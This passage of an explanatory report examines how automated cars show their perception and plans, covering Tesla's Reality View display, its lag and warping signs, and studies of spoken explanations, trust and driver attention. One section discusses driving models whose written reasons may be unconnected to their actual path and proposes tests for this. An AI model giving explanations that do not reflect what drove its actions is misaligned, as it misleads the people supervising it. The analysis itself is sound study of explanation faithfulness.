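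The display also shows the car's plans. Nedelea's *Tesla FSD V15 Makes Your Drive Look Like Grand Theft Auto* describes a floating arrow for the roundabout exit the car will take and a display of the parking space it has chosen. Faisal quotes Tesla's release notes as saying that drivers can "see and control what FSD is planning to do".

Most of what the public knows about how Tesla's display works comes from posts by the company's chief executive, Elon Musk, reported by 钛媒体 and by the Chinese AI news outlet 新智元 in *马斯克把GTA 6搬上特斯拉！FSD端到端实时生世界，一脚油开进3A游戏* (2026). An encoder shared with Tesla's robotaxis and humanoid robot turns the camera images into features 18 times a second. A driving model with about 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) uses these features to output the steering and braking. A separate model with about 1 billion parameters uses the same features to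 generate the picture.

The picture model uses diffusion, learning to turn noise into images. It adds some noise to the last picture it generated, then removes the noise, guided by the newest features. This keeps successive pictures consistent and takes less computation than starting from scratch. Musk says the model uses half of one of the computer's six neural network accelerators.

Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI, gives a different account. Faisal and 新智元 both report that he said the model that drives the car also renders the scene. The two accounts are compatible if Elluswamy counts the encoder and both branches as one model, but a driver could draw very different conclusions from them. The published model sizes don't settle whether the accounts are compatible. IT之家's *马斯克称特斯拉FSD v15实景视图仅动用AI4芯片一个TRIP加速器一半算力* (2026) reports that Elluswamy earlier put the version 15 network at about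 10 billion parameters, which is far more than Musk's two models together. 钛媒体 reports that Tesla has not published the encoder's size or structure.

### How old the picture is

The picture model produces video in blocks of eight frames, at 36 frames a second. Each block takes four encoder cycles. At 18 cycles a second, that is 222 milliseconds, which is also how long the block lasts on the screen. At 50 km/h, the car travels 3.1 m in that time.

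The frames play continuously, so the screen doesn't freeze between blocks, but they may be based on old information. Suppose the model takes the newest features when it starts a block and needs all 222 milliseconds to finish it. The first frame then appears 222 milliseconds after the encoder produced those features, and the eighth appears 194 milliseconds later, when the car has moved 5.8 m. Cameras and encoding add more delay, although the model might compensate by drawing things at their predicted positions.

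The display lags by about 0.4 seconds, a quarter of the time a cautious driver has to notice that something is wrong at the van. In that time, a pedestrian walking at 1.2 m/s covers about half a metre, which is enough to go from hidden to visible. The driving model gets its features directly and does not wait for the picture, so the car may react to the pedestrian before the screen shows them. *Tesla's New Feature Gives You A Virtual Reality View Of Your Car* (deCourville, 2026) also warns of lag. According to 新智元, Musk expects to cut the delay by about 35 percent by feeding the latest features into the picture model at several stages.

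### Warping signs

钛媒体 reports that in early test drives, grass, trees and buildings looked very realistic, but the text on roadside signs drifted and changed shape slightly as the car approached. In *特斯拉车机演示街景画得唬人 路面文字会变形*, smoothY蓝波 (2026) points out that lettering on the road surface also warps in a demonstration video, and advises drivers to look out of the window to find out what is around the car.

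The driving model doesn't receive the picture on the screen, so the car may well have read a speed limit correctly even if the screen shows it distorted. A perfectly drawn sign doesn't show that the car has read it either.

The warping also shows that the model makes up detail, which matters more in the parts of the picture that no camera can see. A virtual camera above the car would show the driver the space behind the van, so the model has to draw something there. It can carry over what it drew earlier, use any trace of a pedestrian who has just walked out of view, or fill the space with ordinary pavement, because that is what usually lies beside a parked van. An object-list display would also leave out a hidden pedestrian, but its plain grey surface looks less like a photograph of empty pavement.

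Reusing earlier frames might also hide uncertainty. In the Ulm films, flickering colours hinted to viewers that the network was uncertain. A model that tends to produce smooth video could turn a fluctuating detection into a steady, solid-looking person, although nobody outside Tesla can tell how often that happens.

### Does the screen show what the car recognises?

The display and driving models receive the same input from the shared encoder, but each learns for itself what to use. In the earlier formula, Tesla has said that the two branches have the same $h$ but has said nothing about $w$. 钛媒体's conclusion that the driving model actually recognises the puddles, potholes and obstacles on the screen therefore does not follow from the shared features. DeCourville makes the milder claim that the picture can help people understand how the vehicle perceives its surroundings.

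Two anecdotes in 新智元's article illustrate the difference between what the screen shows and what the car acts on. One owner was amazed that version 15 could "recognise" ocean waves, because they appeared on the screen. The picture model can evidently draw waves, but a car on a coast road has no need to respond to them, so the driving model may ignore them. In the other anecdote, the screen showed a large branch lying across the lane, and the car backed up a little and drove around it over the grass. The car did respond to the branch, but one success can't show that the display and the driving model always agree, and owners like to share such successes.

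Because the driving model and the picture model share an input, a driver can learn something from Reality View about what the car is able to react to. If the screen correctly shows a pedestrian who has just come into view, the encoder has passed on enough information for the car to react, and any failure to do so must lie in the driving model. That failure is still possible, so seeing the pedestrian on the screen is only weak reassurance. If the screen omits a pedestrian in plain view, either the features lack the pedestrian, in which case the driving model can't respond either, or the picture model has failed to draw them. The driver can't tell which, and should be ready to brake.

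Drivers can check an arrow by seeing whether the car takes the exit it points to. After 200 junctions without a mismatch, a driver could be fairly confident that the arrow is wrong less than 1.5 percent of the time, at least at junctions like those and until the next update. Drivers can't check the display of pedestrians in the same way, because they can't see whether the car slowed for the person on the screen or for a van.

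Drivers can try a small version of the test that changes a displayed item on the parking display. 新智元 reports that when a driver taps a different space in the picture, the car immediately changes course towards it. In a 25-minute test drive described by Nedelea, the YouTuber Sawyer Merritt could see which space the car had chosen, but tapping another while the car was driving itself did nothing. He had to switch to manual, select the space and turn the system back on, and the car then parked there.

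Tesla could run much better tests with a simulator it presented in October 2025. According to 钛媒体, the simulator generates matching video for all eight cameras and responds to the car's steering and braking. Engineers could generate the same street with and without a pedestrian beside the van, and record both what the display shows and the car's speed. Faisal notes that Reality View still needs independent testing in everyday driving.

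### When the car writes its reasons

Some driving models, which engineers call reasoning models, produce a path and a sentence such as "slowing because a pedestrian may step out from behind the van". The sentence can tell a supervising driver the cause of a manoeuvre, which a path can't. But the model generates this explanation, which can be as loosely connected to the driving as a picture on the display.

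The model's design determines how closely the displayed reason can be connected to the planned path. If the model writes the reason first and then plans from it, the reason can influence the path, although a planner that also receives the camera features may ignore the text. If one branch writes the reason while another plans, both outputs may be correct without the reason having influenced the path. If the model writes the reason after choosing the path, the reason may be only a plausible explanation of that choice.

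Time is another constraint. NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026) describes the need for models that can reason within a car's limits on computing power and time, and presents larger models as a foundation for developing them. If a sentence takes half a second to write, a car at 50 km/h travels 7 m before the driver can begin to read it. If the car updates its path several times in that half second, its plan may already have changed. A small model trained to copy a larger model's reasons and paths may also learn to write the explanations without learning to use them.

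The simplest test is whether the reason and the path agree, for example by counting how often the car slows when the sentence mentions slowing. The result has to be compared with the agreement expected by chance. If a car slows in 90 percent of test scenes and the sentences mention slowing in 90 percent, with no connection between the two, they will still agree in 82 percent of scenes (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). A model would have to do clearly better than that for its agreement to be evidence of a connection.

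A more informative test is to edit the stated reason, replacing "pedestrian beside the van, slow down" with "road clear, continue" while leaving the camera images unchanged. If the path stays the same, the sentence did not control it. If the car speeds up, the sentence influenced the driving. That makes it useful to a supervisor, but it also means that one badly written sentence could override the camera images. A safe design would need a separate check on the path, so that a false "road clear" could not send the car past the van at 50 km/h.

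A displayed sentence can also match the car's action but give the wrong reason for it. The car might slow only because the gap beside the van is narrow, while the sentence gives the pedestrian as the reason. An agreement test would count this as a success, since the sentence mentions slowing and the car slows. To catch the error, engineers would have to remove the pedestrian from the recording and see whether the car still slows just as much, which a driver on the street cannot do.

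## Spoken reasons, sounds and vehicle motion

A true reason helps a supervising driver only if it arrives in time, and reading it takes the driver's eyes off the road. Speech, tones, light, vibration and the car's own movement can all reach a driver who is watching the van, but they convey much less information than a picture, and speech is slow.

### What each signal can carry

People speak at roughly 150 words a minute, so "Slowing, pedestrian behind van" takes 1.6 seconds, and a car at 50 km/h covers 22 m before the message ends. That delay does no harm if the car is already braking. But a supervising driver most needs messages that reveal a bad plan, such as "Passing van" when the driver thinks the car should stop. That message takes 0.8 seconds, almost half of the 1.7 seconds that a cautious driver has to notice a problem and decide to brake. If it starts a second late, it ends after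 the 1.7 seconds have passed.

| Signal | What it can carry | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Spoken message | The object, the reason and the manoeuvre | Takes a second or more, and competes with conversation |
| Written message | The same | Takes the driver's eyes off the road |
| Tone | That something needs attention, and how urgently | Gives neither the place nor the cause |
| Light at the edge of vision | Which side, or how sure the system is | Easy to miss in sunlight, and the driver must learn what it means |
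| Seat vibration | Which side, and how urgently | Few distinct patterns, and a rough road can mask them |
| Small movement of the car | The direction of the next manoeuvre | Resembles imprecise steering |

Light suits information that changes continuously, such as the system's confidence. *A transparency paradox?* (Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2025) cites research by Kunze and colleagues in which displaying the car's uncertainty at the edge of the driver's vision lowered workload and improved takeovers.

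In a silent failure, signals triggered by a detection stay off, but announcing the planned manoeuvre can still reveal the error, as can displaying the planned path.

### Movement as a signal

The car can also signal with its movement. Before pulling out, it might shift 30 cm towards the centre line over two seconds. If it does so smoothly, the sideways acceleration peaks at about 0.5 m/s², roughly a quarter of the deceleration needed to stop gently behind the van. An attentive driver would probably feel that without looking. In Li's simulator experiment, an oncoming vehicle's sideways movement helped drivers understand whether it was giving way.

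The driver inside the car may misread the same movement. Viewers of the Madrid motorway clips sometimes mistook a slight drift for a lane change, while some drivers on the Swedish test track did nothing when their car left its lane.

Braking early works better as a signal. If the car waits one second before its gentle stop behind the van, it has to brake at 2.3 m/s², which is still comfortable, but a driver expecting it to stop spends that second wondering whether it will. Braking early gives the driver information with almost no drawback, although it doesn't show whether the car is slowing for the van or the pedestrian.

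### "What" messages and "why" messages

Words can answer that question. A "what" message names the manoeuvre, such as "turning left", and a "why" message gives its cause, such as "vehicle approaching". When the driver feels the car slow 40 m from the van, "slowing" adds nothing, but "pedestrian ahead" shows that the car has detected something besides the van. A "what" message is more useful before the car changes speed or direction, or when it will continue as before.

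In *Why did my car just do that?*, Koo, Kwac and colleagues (2014) compared messages about what the car was doing with messages about why, in an early simulator experiment at Stanford. Sixty-four students drove a 12 km course for about half an hour. They controlled the car themselves, but it braked automatically when debris or a jaywalker suddenly appeared. One group heard "Car is braking" (a "how" message in the paper's terms), another heard "Obstacle ahead", a third heard "Car is braking due to obstacle ahead", and a fourth heard nothing.

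Students who heard a reason rated the car more highly than those who didn't. According to the paper, students felt best with the reason alone and worst with the combined message, although its printed mood averages contradict its scoring rule. However, those who heard the combined message ran off the edge of the road 1.1 times on average, compared with 2.8 times for those who heard only the "how" message, "Car is braking". Without the "how" message, adding a reason made no difference to their driving.

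The message people liked least went with the safest driving. Koo and colleagues suggest that "Car is braking" made drivers feel that the car was in charge, so they became passive even about steering, which was still their job. This is plausible, but the evidence is thin. The researchers compared six measures of driving, including collisions and missed stop signs, and only the steering measure differed. If the measures were unrelated and the messages had no effect, at least one of the six would still look significant about one time in four. The students were also driving, so the experiment can't show which message helps someone who is only supervising.

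*Look who's talking now* (Du, Haspiel and colleagues, 2019) reviews three later experiments. Each tested one kind of message, so none could show whether "why" alone beats the combination. In a 2016 study by Koo's group, a reason given in advance lowered anxiety and made drivers more alert. Forster and colleagues found that people trusted a car more when it announced its actions aloud. Körber and colleagues found that giving people a reason after a request to take over improved how well they felt they understood the system but not their trust in it.

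The annoyance may not be general either. In a study by Du and colleagues, combined messages such as "Oversized vehicle blocking roadway. Slowing down" had no significant effect on anxiety or mental workload. However, the participants were passengers in a simulated Level 4 car and had nothing else to do while they listened.

### What an explanation should add

Suppose the car stops at a green light because it has detected an ambulance that the driver can't yet see. The spoken message "Stopping" doesn't explain why, and the stop looks like a fault because the driver expects cars to go on green. Wiegand, Schmidmaier and colleagues (2019), in *I Drive — You Trust*, studied what an explanation should contain when a manoeuvre has no obvious cause. They compared experts' and ordinary users' mental models of an automated car, then designed an explanation to add the most important parts of the experts'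 model to the users' own.

The team interviewed eight people and tested a prototype screen with 16. Participants could select from nine elements, including the detected objects, their predicted movement, the car's own predicted movement, its route and the range of its sensors. They found the detected objects and their predicted movement most important for understanding the situation. A spoken message such as "Ambulance crossing from the left" gives both in two seconds.

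This seems to conflict with the 2022 Ulm study, in which forecasts made the display more tiring and lowered people's opinion of the car. But the Ulm viewers saw forecasts for everyone on the street throughout the ride, while Wiegand's participants were trying to understand one puzzling event that had already happened. A spoken forecast of what the road user who caused the manoeuvre will do may be useful even if forecasts for everyone else are a nuisance.

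Wiegand and colleagues also report that participants' situation awareness rose significantly after they saw the explanation. This is a weak test, because almost anyone understands an event better after learning its cause.

Manoeuvres that puzzle drivers may become more common. *Exploration of Smart Infrastructure for Drivers of Autonomous Vehicles* (Wiegand, 2020) describes cars that receive information from roadside sensors about events several kilometres away. Such a car might slow on an empty motorway for a reason nobody inside could check.

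An explanation can also name the car's aim. *People attribute purpose to autonomous vehicles when explaining their behavior* (2025) draws on two surveys, one in which 54 people explained the behaviour of such vehicles in 14 scenarios and another in which 356 people judged the explanations. According to the paper, people tend to explain what the vehicle does by its purpose. This can help a supervising driver because "waiting for the van to move", unlike "van ahead", indicates what the car will do next.

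Human drivers' explanations are too long for automated vehicles to copy. *NARRATE* (Yousefi Zadeh, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) recorded 35 experienced drivers in Brisbane explaining 2,050 of their own manoeuvres and other driving events. The median explanation was 13 words long during the drive and 19 words long in an interview afterwards. Thirteen words take about five seconds to speak, and a car at 50 km/h travels about 70 metres in that time. The drivers weren't trying to warn anybody, and the researchers asked for reasons only after a manoeuvre was over, so the recordings are better for teaching software which facts drivers consider relevant than when to speak.

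A good explanation is also hard to define. Three annotators marked where drivers' explanations mentioned what the driver had noticed, what it meant and what might happen next. In the sample all three labelled, one annotator found predictions in 13 percent of the explanations, while the others found them in 60 and 72 percent.

### When people ask for an explanation

Most manoeuvres need no explanation. In *TimelyTale*, Kim, Hwang and colleagues (2024) drove 29 people along a 14.8 km route of city streets and faster roads, using the Wizard-of-Oz method. Passengers could read, eat or use their phones. Whenever they wanted to know more about what the car was doing, they said "now" and described the explanation they needed.

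Passengers asked 4.5 times on average in a ride of about 30 minutes. Two never asked, and four asked more than ten times each, one of them 19 times. Those four made at least 40 percent of all requests, so the averages reflect a few curious people more than passengers in general.

| What passengers asked about | Share of requests about actions |
|---|---|
| Stopping | 30% |
| Slowing down | 23% |
| Turning | 17% |
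| Changing lane | 14% |
| Starting | 7% |
| Speeding up | 5% |

About half the requests were for "what" information alone, and the other half were for both "what" and "why". Nobody wanted only the reason, which was the message that the students in Koo's study liked best. The difference makes sense if a driver can tell that the car is braking, while a passenger reading a magazine first has to find out what just happened. The method may also have contributed, since the researchers sometimes asked follow-up questions and sorted the answers into actions and reasons. People usually wanted reasons for stopping and slowing, but not for turns and lane changes.

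Passengers asked most often while relaxing or looking out of the window, and less often while reading or using a phone. Kim and colleagues suggest that people need some awareness of the road before they have a question about it. If so, the number of requests is a poor guide to who needs information, because passengers who are less aware of the road will ask less often.

The team also trained software to recognise when passengers wanted an explanation, using the car's movements and a wristband that measured heartbeat and sweating. It detected 74 percent of these moments, and 76 percent of its detections were correct. It did nearly as well without the wristband. The researchers split the data by request rather than by passenger, so the software may have been tested on passengers whose data it was trained on. They also accepted any moment within five seconds before or after a request, which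 is close enough for a curious passenger but not for a driver who might have to brake.

Another option is to explain only when the traffic looks risky. Kim, Yeo and colleagues (2023), in *What and When to Explain?*, tried this with visual explanations on real roads. They found that an estimate of risk could control the timing, especially when passengers had too much information. But if the car estimated risk only from what it had detected, the explanation would stay off in a silent failure.

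### Before or after the manoeuvre

Du and colleagues tested the timing of explanations. Thirty-two people each took four drives of six to eight minutes in a simulated Level 4 car, which made three unexpected but reasonable manoeuvres per drive. The car gave no explanations in one drive, explained each manoeuvre seven seconds beforehand in another, and explained it within a second afterwards in another. In the remaining drive, it described what it proposed to do and asked for permission, for example "Vehicle with hazard lights ahead, slow down?"

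People trusted the car most when it explained its actions beforehand. Explaining afterwards produced no more trust than giving no explanation. Asking permission did not help much. It raised the car's position when people ranked the four drives by trust, but they rated the car as less intelligent than when it explained itself and acted without asking.

The paper lists a different set of three events for each kind of explanation, so some of the difference in trust might come from the events. The drive with explanations afterwards included a truck that stopped abruptly, while the drive with explanations beforehand had an oversized vehicle, heavy traffic and an approaching police car.

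Seven seconds is also long enough for a car at 50 km/h to travel 97 m, so the car would have to announce its plan for the van well before the driver in the example has 60 m left. The car can do this for a detour and sometimes for a parked van, but not for a pedestrian who steps into the road. For sudden hazards, a tone or the braking itself has to come first, and the reason can follow.

A reason given after a manoeuvre can't help the driver decide whether to take over, but it might help them predict a similar one next time. The British driver who panicked behind the lorry might have recognised the same acceleration on his next trip if a message had explained afterwards that his Mercedes was closing a gap. Körber's result fits this idea, since people felt they understood the system better but didn't trust it more, which is good for someone who has to keep supervising. Du and colleagues measured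 only attitudes and workload, so their experiment can't show whether reasons given afterwards helped people predict the next manoeuvre.

### The wish to take control

Explanations might also stop people from intervening when the car is right. The best evidence that information can do this comes from the simulated overtakes in fog, which drivers cancelled far less often when they could check a map. It is less clear whether speech has the same effect. In Du's experiment nobody took over, because the researchers had told them not to.

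Omeiza and colleagues studied how specific a spoken explanation should be when the car makes mistakes. In virtual reality, 39 people rode in a Level 4 car that sometimes misclassified other road users, for example mistaking a van for a bus. Specific explanations could reveal errors that vague ones hid. The team expected that passengers who kept hearing wrong explanations would want to take over, which the simulator did not allow.

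Specific explanations that revealed errors made people more anxious. Vague explanations hid every error, but people felt no safer with them than with specific explanations that revealed only a few. Hearing that the car has confused a van with a bus probably only unsettles a robotaxi passenger, but a Level 2 driver learns from it that the car's detection can be wrong, and has good reason to move a foot towards the brake.

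## Effects on trust and attention

Most experiments on displays asked people how much they trusted the car, and researchers often count a rise as a success. That makes sense for robotaxi passengers, who only choose whether to ride. For a supervising driver, a rise could mean that they now understand the car or that they have stopped checking it. A Level 2 driver who has heard the car wrongly identify a van as a bus, and has moved a foot towards the brake, is supervising better than before but would probably give the car a lower trust rating.

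### Three drivers and ten failures

An invented example shows how the choice of measure can change how a display is judged. Three people supervise the same car through the same 100 situations, such as passing a parked van. The car's plan is safe in 90 situations and unsafe in 10, where the driver has to intervene. One driver has no display, another has a "checking" display that makes unsafe plans easier to recognise, and the third has a "reassuring" display whose polished graphics make the car look competent.

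| | No display | Checking display | Reassuring display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust rating (1 to 7) | 4.5 | 4.5 | 5.8 |
| Failures caught (of 10) | 6 | 9 | 4 |
| Needless interventions (in 90 safe situations) | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| All interventions | 15 | 15 | 7 |
| Situations handled correctly (of 100) | 87 | 93 | 91 |

Trust ratings are higher for the reassuring display, although the driver using it misses six failures. The total number of interventions is the same with the checking display as with no display, so that measure shows no benefit. The number of situations handled correctly is also misleading. The reassuring display scores better than no display on this measure because safe situations greatly outnumber failures, and a driver who rarely intervenes is right in nearly all the safe ones. The imbalance is far larger in a real car. If one situation in 10,000 is a failure, a driver who never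 intervenes is right 99.99 percent of the time.

The share of failures caught does separate the displays, but only alongside the needless interventions, since a driver who braked every time would catch all ten. Signal detection theory, a standard way of analysing such decisions, combines the two:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

Here $H$ is the share of failures caught and $F$ is the share of safe situations that the driver interrupts. The function $z$ converts a share into standard deviations from the mean of a normal curve, so that 50 percent becomes 0 and 90 percent becomes 1.28. $d'$ measures how well drivers can tell failures from safe manoeuvres, regardless of how readily they brake. It is 1.5 with no display, 2.8 with the checking display and 1.6 with the reassuring one. The reassured driver is about as good at recognising failures as the driver with no display, but less willing to act.

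Making drivers less willing to intervene is not always bad. Compared with no display, the reassuring display leads to two more missed failures and six fewer needless interventions, so it is an improvement if a missed failure is less than three times as bad as a needless intervention. That trade would be unacceptable if the missed failure involved a pedestrian behind a van. In a Level 4 car that handles every situation safely, like the one Woide and colleagues studied in foggy overtakes, every intervention is needless.

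Real displays have also moved trust and supervision in opposite directions. *Multi-Session User Experience Assessments of Computationally Optimized Automated Vehicle Functionality Visualizations* describes a study by Helldin and colleagues in which drivers who saw bars showing the automation's uncertainty took control sooner and trusted it less. In a study by Beller and colleagues, a simple face-like symbol for uncertainty raised both trust and situation awareness. A trust rating therefore can't show whether supervision has improved or worsened.

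Intervention counts can be misleading about cars as well as displays. Tesla claims that version 15 of Full Self-Driving cut critical interventions 25-fold, but Nedelea points out that it doesn't give the starting figure. Interventions can also fall because drivers miss more failures, as in the example, where they fall from 15 to 7 with the same car.

### What researchers can measure, and where

| Measure | What it can show | What it misses |
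|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | How people feel about the car | Whether they would brake |
| Prediction accuracy | Whether people's expectations match the car's next manoeuvre | Whether they would be watching, or act in time |
| Gaze | Where the eyes point, and for how long | Whether the driver understood what was there |
| Takeover time | How quickly drivers act in a failure | Drivers who never act |
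| Needless takeovers | Whether drivers interrupt safe manoeuvres | Whether they would catch unsafe ones |

The trust people report in questionnaires can differ from the trust they show in their behaviour. In *An Investigation of Drivers' Dynamic Situational Trust in Conditionally Automated Driving*, Ayoub, Avetisyan and colleagues (2021) led some participants to trust a system too much and others to trust it too little, then varied its accuracy between 70, 80 and 95 percent. Both groups quickly adjusted their reported trust to match the accuracy. However, those who started with too much trust still agreed with the system more often, a difference that questionnaires alone would not have shown.

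Prediction accuracy is closer than trust to what a supervisor needs. Jansen, Colley and colleagues (2024), in *Visualizing imperfect situation detection and prediction in automated vehicles*, cite an experiment by Omeiza and colleagues in which explanations of causes helped people predict the vehicle's next action but did not directly increase trust.

Average takeover times are biased because they can include only the drivers who took over. If a display makes the slowest drivers miss a failure altogether, the average falls, which looks like an improvement. Researchers should therefore report the number of drivers who never took over alongside the average.

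The setting limits which of these measures are possible. Hundreds of people can watch a video online, rate it and predict what the car will do, but they have no controls and no reason to look away. In a simulator, researchers can stage a pedestrian stepping out and record every takeover, but nobody can get hurt and participants expect something to happen. Public roads have real danger and boredom, so they are the best place to measure where drivers look over weeks of ordinary trips. However, researchers can't stage a dangerous failure there and must wait a long time for one to occur. On the Swedish test track, researchers combined a real car with a staged obstacle, though some drivers still thought of it as a test.

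Studying failures also takes many participants. Researchers may show each person only one failure, because a second would be less of a surprise. They would then need about 32 people per group for an 80 percent chance of detecting that a display raises the share of failures caught from 60 to 90 percent, and about 97 per group to detect a harmful fall from 60 to 40 percent. They can collect a trust rating from every person after every ride, so a much smaller experiment can produce a significant result for trust.

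### Four displays, one level of trust

*How Should Automated Vehicles Communicate Critical Situations?* (Colley, Krauß and colleagues, 2021) compared four displays in virtual reality and found that they barely differed, which makes it a good example of how much ratings can show. Twenty people each took five rides of about three minutes in a simulated Tesla. On each ride, a child chasing a ball, a blind person and a dog crossed the road, and the car stopped for all of them. One ride had no display. The other four each had a different one: a warning symbol with text on a head-up display, a turquoise ring around the person or dog with text beside it, a strip of light pointing towards them, or colours on all the important objects showing the priority the car gave them.

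| Average rating | No display | Head-up symbol | Ring on the object | Light strip | Priority colours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 3.8 | 5.4 | 5.7 | 5.5 | 5.4 |
| Who should be in control (1 = me, 7 = the car) | 3.3 | 4.9 | 5.2 | 4.7 | 5.1 |
| Speed control (1 to 6) | 4.1 | 4.9 | 5.0 | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| Mental effort (1 to 20) | 5.4 | 3.9 | 4.0 | 3.5 | 6.8 |

The car drove identically every time, yet people rated its speed control significantly higher with the head-up symbol or the ring. Colley and colleagues attribute this to the halo effect, in which a good impression of one quality improves people's opinion of unrelated ones. They welcome people's greater willingness to leave the car in control, but in a Level 2 car the same change would be a reason for concern.

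The extra trust was justified here, because the simulated car never failed to detect anyone. People with a display also estimated more accurately how far away the car could recognise such situations. The true distance was 17 m, and average estimates were 4.5 m without a display and 7 to 9.5 m with one. But the experiment could not show whether a display would make people trust an unreliable car, because it included no such car and participants could not take over. A supervising driver would also need the information well before the car was 17 m from the hazard.

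The four displays were very different but scored almost the same on trust. The design may hardly matter, or trust ratings may not be sensitive enough to detect differences that do matter. Colley and colleagues raise the second possibility because people ranked the head-up symbol and the ring well above the priority colours.

### Visible errors and unchanged trust

People might trust a car less after watching it make mistakes. In a 2024 study, Jansen and colleagues asked 22 people to each upload a video of traffic that they thought would be difficult for an automated vehicle. Software added the same kinds of colours and pedestrian symbols as in the earlier Ulm films, and each person rated their own video with and without these marks.

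The marks revealed many errors. The software detected pedestrians in a shop window and in pictures on a passing bus, classified rubbish containers as cars and missed cars directly ahead. One participant found the number of false pedestrians "shocking". Yet average trust was 3.11 out of 5 without the marks and 3.09 with them, and the rating for recognising pedestrians was 4.73 out of 7 in both cases. Participants even rated the steering higher with the marks, 5.7 against 5.2, although the software was not steering and they had filmed ordinary traffic, some of them from the pavement.

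Ratings that stay the same after such errors seem to indicate overtrust, but Jansen and colleagues suggest that people's trust already matched what the system could do. The experiment can't settle this because it didn't measure how much trust the system deserved, and a rating of 3.1 is only the middle of the scale. Some errors did lower people's ratings. The rating for recognising signs fell from 5.1 to 3.7, and ratings on one question about the car's performance in the situation also dropped significantly. Because the study had only 22 volunteers, mostly young and half of them students, the safest conclusion is that seeing errors lowers specific ratings more readily than general trust.

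Colley and colleagues, by contrast, interpreted the high ratings from viewers in their 2022 study as overtrust. Jansen and colleagues repeated part of that experiment with 76 Americans, comparing no display with one showing detections, forecasts and the planned path together. Trust again did not change significantly (3.1 and 3.2), but mental effort rose from 9.5 to 12.0 out of 20.

Colley, Krauß and colleagues cite research by Kraus and colleagues in which high transparency prevented trust from falling after a malfunction. This is good if drivers have learned exactly when the fault occurs and watch for it, but not if the explanation merely makes them forgive it. Kraus and colleagues (2019), in *The More You Know*, recommend that tutorials and displays cover the system's limits as well as its abilities. Brandt and colleagues (2025), in *Visualizing Detection Algorithms of Highly Automated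 Vehicles*, warn that badly chosen explanations can cause overtrust and complacency.

### Modelling when people take over

Tanevska, Ratheesh Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Blending Participatory Design and Artificial Awareness for Trustworthy Autonomous Vehicles*, asked people what they would do rather than how they felt. They showed 206 drivers, recruited online, still pictures of two drives, each in three scenes. On a highway, another car cut in dangerously. On a suburban street, the automated car slowed to 20 km/h for no visible reason, and then a school appeared from behind some trees. Half the participants saw a minimal display like a navigation screen, and the others saw one that showed everything the car was processing and its upcoming actions.

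After each scene, participants chose from actions such as checking their phone, watching the road or taking control. The researchers sorted the answers into Normal, Alert and Takeover states and calculated how often people moved from one to another. They used these rates in a Markov chain, a model in which the chance of each next state depends only on the current one. For instance, 57 people were Alert before the other car cut in on the highway, and 25 of them then took over, so the probability of moving from Alert to Takeover was 43.9 percent.

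| State before the other car cut in | Took over, full display | Took over, minimal display |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 34.3% | 19.7% |
| Alert | 33.3% | 51.5% |
| Already in Takeover | 87.5% | 80.0% |

The differences between the full and minimal displays were not statistically significant on the highway (p = 0.326) or the suburban street (p = 0.593), although the full display seems to have made relaxed drivers more likely to take over and alert drivers less likely. The percentages imply that 39 of 102 people with the full display were in the Takeover state after the cut-in, and 37 of 104 with the minimal one. The paper's abstract nevertheless lists transparency among the things that can change the model significantly. The road had a clear effect, and the differences between men and women were only just significant.

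The suburban street is a rare case where needless takeovers can be counted. The tables imply that 24 of the 206 participants were in the Takeover state after the car correctly slowed. Half of those 24 gave back some control once they could see the school. This conflicts with the paper's conclusion that people who take over are very unlikely to hand control back, and suggests that a visible reason can restore reliance. Participants chose answers under a picture, with unlimited time, so these results are evidence of what they think they would do.

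### Tuning a display until people trust it

If trust is a poor measure, it is an even worse goal to design for. In the multi-session study, software tailored a windscreen display to each viewer. It could adjust 16 settings, including whether to show detections, forecasts and the planned path, and how transparent or large to make them. After each short simulated ride, it chose the next design using the viewer's ratings of trust, safety, mental effort and other qualities. Seventy-four Americans took part over three days. The software continued adjusting the display each day for some of them and kept the first day's design for the rest.

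Among participants whose display kept changing, trust rose from 4.3 to 4.7 out of 5 and mental effort fell from 7.3 to 4.4 out of 20. Part of the improvement may come from people liking something they helped design, as they felt far more strongly that the display was their own. Comfort was a sensible aim because the simulated car was Level 4. In a Level 2 car, the method could do harm by removing the flickering marks that viewers dislike but that show the car's uncertainty.

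Low mental effort is also an ambiguous goal for drivers who supervise the vehicle. Comparing the marks with the street takes effort, and a driver who has stopped doing it will report an easier ride. But effort can also come from unhelpful clutter. The priority colours in virtual reality were the most tiring of the four displays and produced no more trust. In *Investigating Explanations in Conditional and Highly Automated Driving* (2022), explanations that helped people understand the situation raised trust most but also increased mental workload, especially when they were only visual.

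### Where drivers look

Even a perfect display can take the driver's eyes off the road. Researchers measure this by tracking the driver's eyes with cameras and dividing the view into areas, such as the road ahead, the mirror and the screen. *Supporting Car-Following Behavior through V2V-Based Beyond-Visual-Range Information Display* (2025) describes a typical procedure. A glance lasts from the moment the gaze moves to an area until it starts to leave, and the researchers ignore anything shorter than a tenth of a second. They calculate the share of time the driver looks at each area and the average length of a glance.

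The share of time a driver spends looking at a screen and the length of each glance both matter. A driver who looks at a screen for 10 percent of a minute might take ten glances of 0.6 seconds or one of six seconds. At 50 km/h, the car travels 8 m during each short glance and 83 m during the long one, which is more than the distance to the van.

*Predicting Multitasking in Manual and Automated Driving with Optimal Supervisory Control* (Jokinen, Ebel and Kujala, 2025) presents a computer model of why drivers look away for as long as they do. While the simulated driver looks at a screen, it becomes less certain about what is happening on the road. It looks back when doing so becomes more valuable than continuing the screen task. When lane centring is on, the value of driving falls more slowly because the simulated driver has learned to tolerate more uncertainty, so its glances at the screen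 last longer. The model reproduced how glances varied in a laboratory experiment and in recordings of people using in-car screens on real roads.

In Jokinen and colleagues' model, trust is a tolerance for not knowing what is on the road. If a display raises that tolerance without making the car any safer, the model predicts that drivers will look away for longer. Jokinen and colleagues did not test this with displays of the car's detections or plans. *Situational Awareness, Driver's Trust in Automated Driving Systems and Secondary Task Performance* (Petersen, Robert and colleagues, 2019) reports a result compatible with this prediction. Better situation awareness raised drivers' trust, and they did better at a task unrelated to driving. That is a benefit when drivers are allowed to do something else, but Level 2 drivers are not allowed to.

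Automation also changes which instruments drivers look at. In the simulator study *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes* (2026), drivers shifted their gaze to the speedometer about a third as often with automation on as when driving themselves. Drivers could easily miss a silent message beside the speedometer.

### Reality View and the windscreen

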